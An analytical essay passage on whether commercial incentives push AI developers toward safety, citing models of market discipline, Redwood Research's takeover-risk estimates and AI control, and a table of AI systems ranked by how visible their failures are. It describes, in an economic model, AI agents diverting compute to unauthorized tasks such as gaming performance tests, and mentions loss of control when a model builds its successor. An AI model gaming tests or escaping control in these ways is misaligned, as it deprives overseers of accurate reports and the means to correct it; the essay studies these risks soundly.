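A developer chooses the monitoring if it cares about risk and the refusals if it wants permission. Lenders that wrote long memos about fairer models they never meant to adopt had the same incentive as a developer that wants permission. The table also shows how much the benefit of a larger safety budget depends on the developer. If the budget doubled, the first developer to benefit might use the increase to add refusals.

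A regulator could in principle avoid this by capping the risk and letting developers choose the measures. Redwood Research thinks this is unlikely to work for the risk of AI taking over. It expects companies to impose a risk of perhaps 10 or 20% a year, and regulators who believed that estimate would take far more drastic action than setting a cap. If a company does pass an official risk assessment, it is more likely that the assessment was wrong than that the risk was low. This is a strong claim that depends on the high estimate of risk, but the practical advice holds at lower estimates too. People who want gatekeepers to improve safety should favor measures that outsiders can check and that still work when the company isn't committed to them. One example is AI control, which means preventing an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to.

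### The case for expecting safety to pay

There is still a good case that wider permission will often be an effective reason to make AI safer. A developer that gains from a constraint will adopt it without a law, an international agreement or any change in its values. This is a large advantage when legislatures move slowly and developers are in several countries. Engineers who want safeguards can also give the sales department a commercial reason to support them.

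Competition may favor safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build products on the same language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Each agency loses money when its chatbot makes mistakes. In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profits, because a safer product takes customers from the others. The developer of the underlying language model may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. A minimum standard raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption.

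Some systems hardly sell unless they are safe. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, for which the safety tax may be small or even negative. Some design choices also improve both safety and performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that models perform better and are easier to oversee when they reason in writing. A developer that earns more from wider use can also afford more safety research, so the revenue from adopting one constraint could fund the next.

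The strongest reply to the arithmetic of total risk is that people who can't use a safe system may use a dangerous one. In the earlier example, the constrained system gained 200,000 uses. Suppose people would otherwise have done that work with a rival's system that has a 1 in a million chance of disaster per use. All 300,000 uses would then have carried that risk, and the chance of at least one disaster would have been 25.9%, compared with 13.9% with the constrained system. The constrained system lowers total risk as long as the system it replaces has a chance of disaster above 1 in 4 million per use. Wider use is therefore reassuring when it replaces use of a more dangerous system, but worrying when nobody would otherwise have given the work to an AI.

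This argument is convincing for ordinary failures, which customers notice and companies pay for. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes and assumes that better safety training doesn't make the language model less useful. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a loss falls on everyone. In its model, AI agents divide their computing power between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as gaming a performance test. As agents divert more power, companies want fewer workers and wages fall. This makes the remaining useful work more profitable, which gives the agents some reason to return to it. But if diverting power also makes a disaster more likely, and the disaster would reduce profits more than it would reduce the agents' reward from gaming tests, useful work loses its appeal. The economy can then get stuck with a lot of diversion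 and low profits.

Pinter also finds that if all companies spend more on checking their agents, people aren't necessarily better off, because wages rise and undo some of the effect. However, moving a little money from AI capacity to checking can make people better off. Competition can reward safety that customers can see, but customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster that would harm customers and non-customers alike.

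### Which AI systems resemble lending

The AI systems most like underwriting models make many similar decisions, fail often enough for people to count the failures, and do limited damage each time they fail. Someone other than the developer also has to approve or buy them.

| System | How soon failures show | Worst likely failure | Outside gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriting model | Months to years | Unfair or bad loans | Examiners, loan buyers |
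| Software that reads medical scans | Months to years | Missed or false diagnoses | Medical regulator, hospitals |
| Customer service chatbot | Days to weeks | Bad advice, lost customers | The company that buys it |
| Self-driving car | At once for crashes | Deaths, possibly in many cars with the same flaw | Transport regulators, buyers |
| Coding agent with limited access | Hours to months | Damage inside the limits, if they hold | The programmer or employer |
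| Advanced model on public release | Uncertain | Large-scale misuse | Mostly the developer |
| Advanced model used to build its successor | Uncertain, perhaps too late | Loss of control over AI | Generally none |

Medical software is probably the closest match to lending, since its makers depend on a regulator's permission even more than lenders do. Self-driving cars also fit well, because a regulator can allow them on highways first and use their crash record there to decide whether to allow them on city streets. City streets are harder to drive on, though, so a good highway record is only partial evidence.

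The same model can belong in more than one row. A company that uses an advanced model to answer customers' questions about refunds can count the complaints and give the model more to do as they fall. The developer may also be using the same model to run experiments on its successor, and could learn almost nothing from the complaint figures about whether that was safe.
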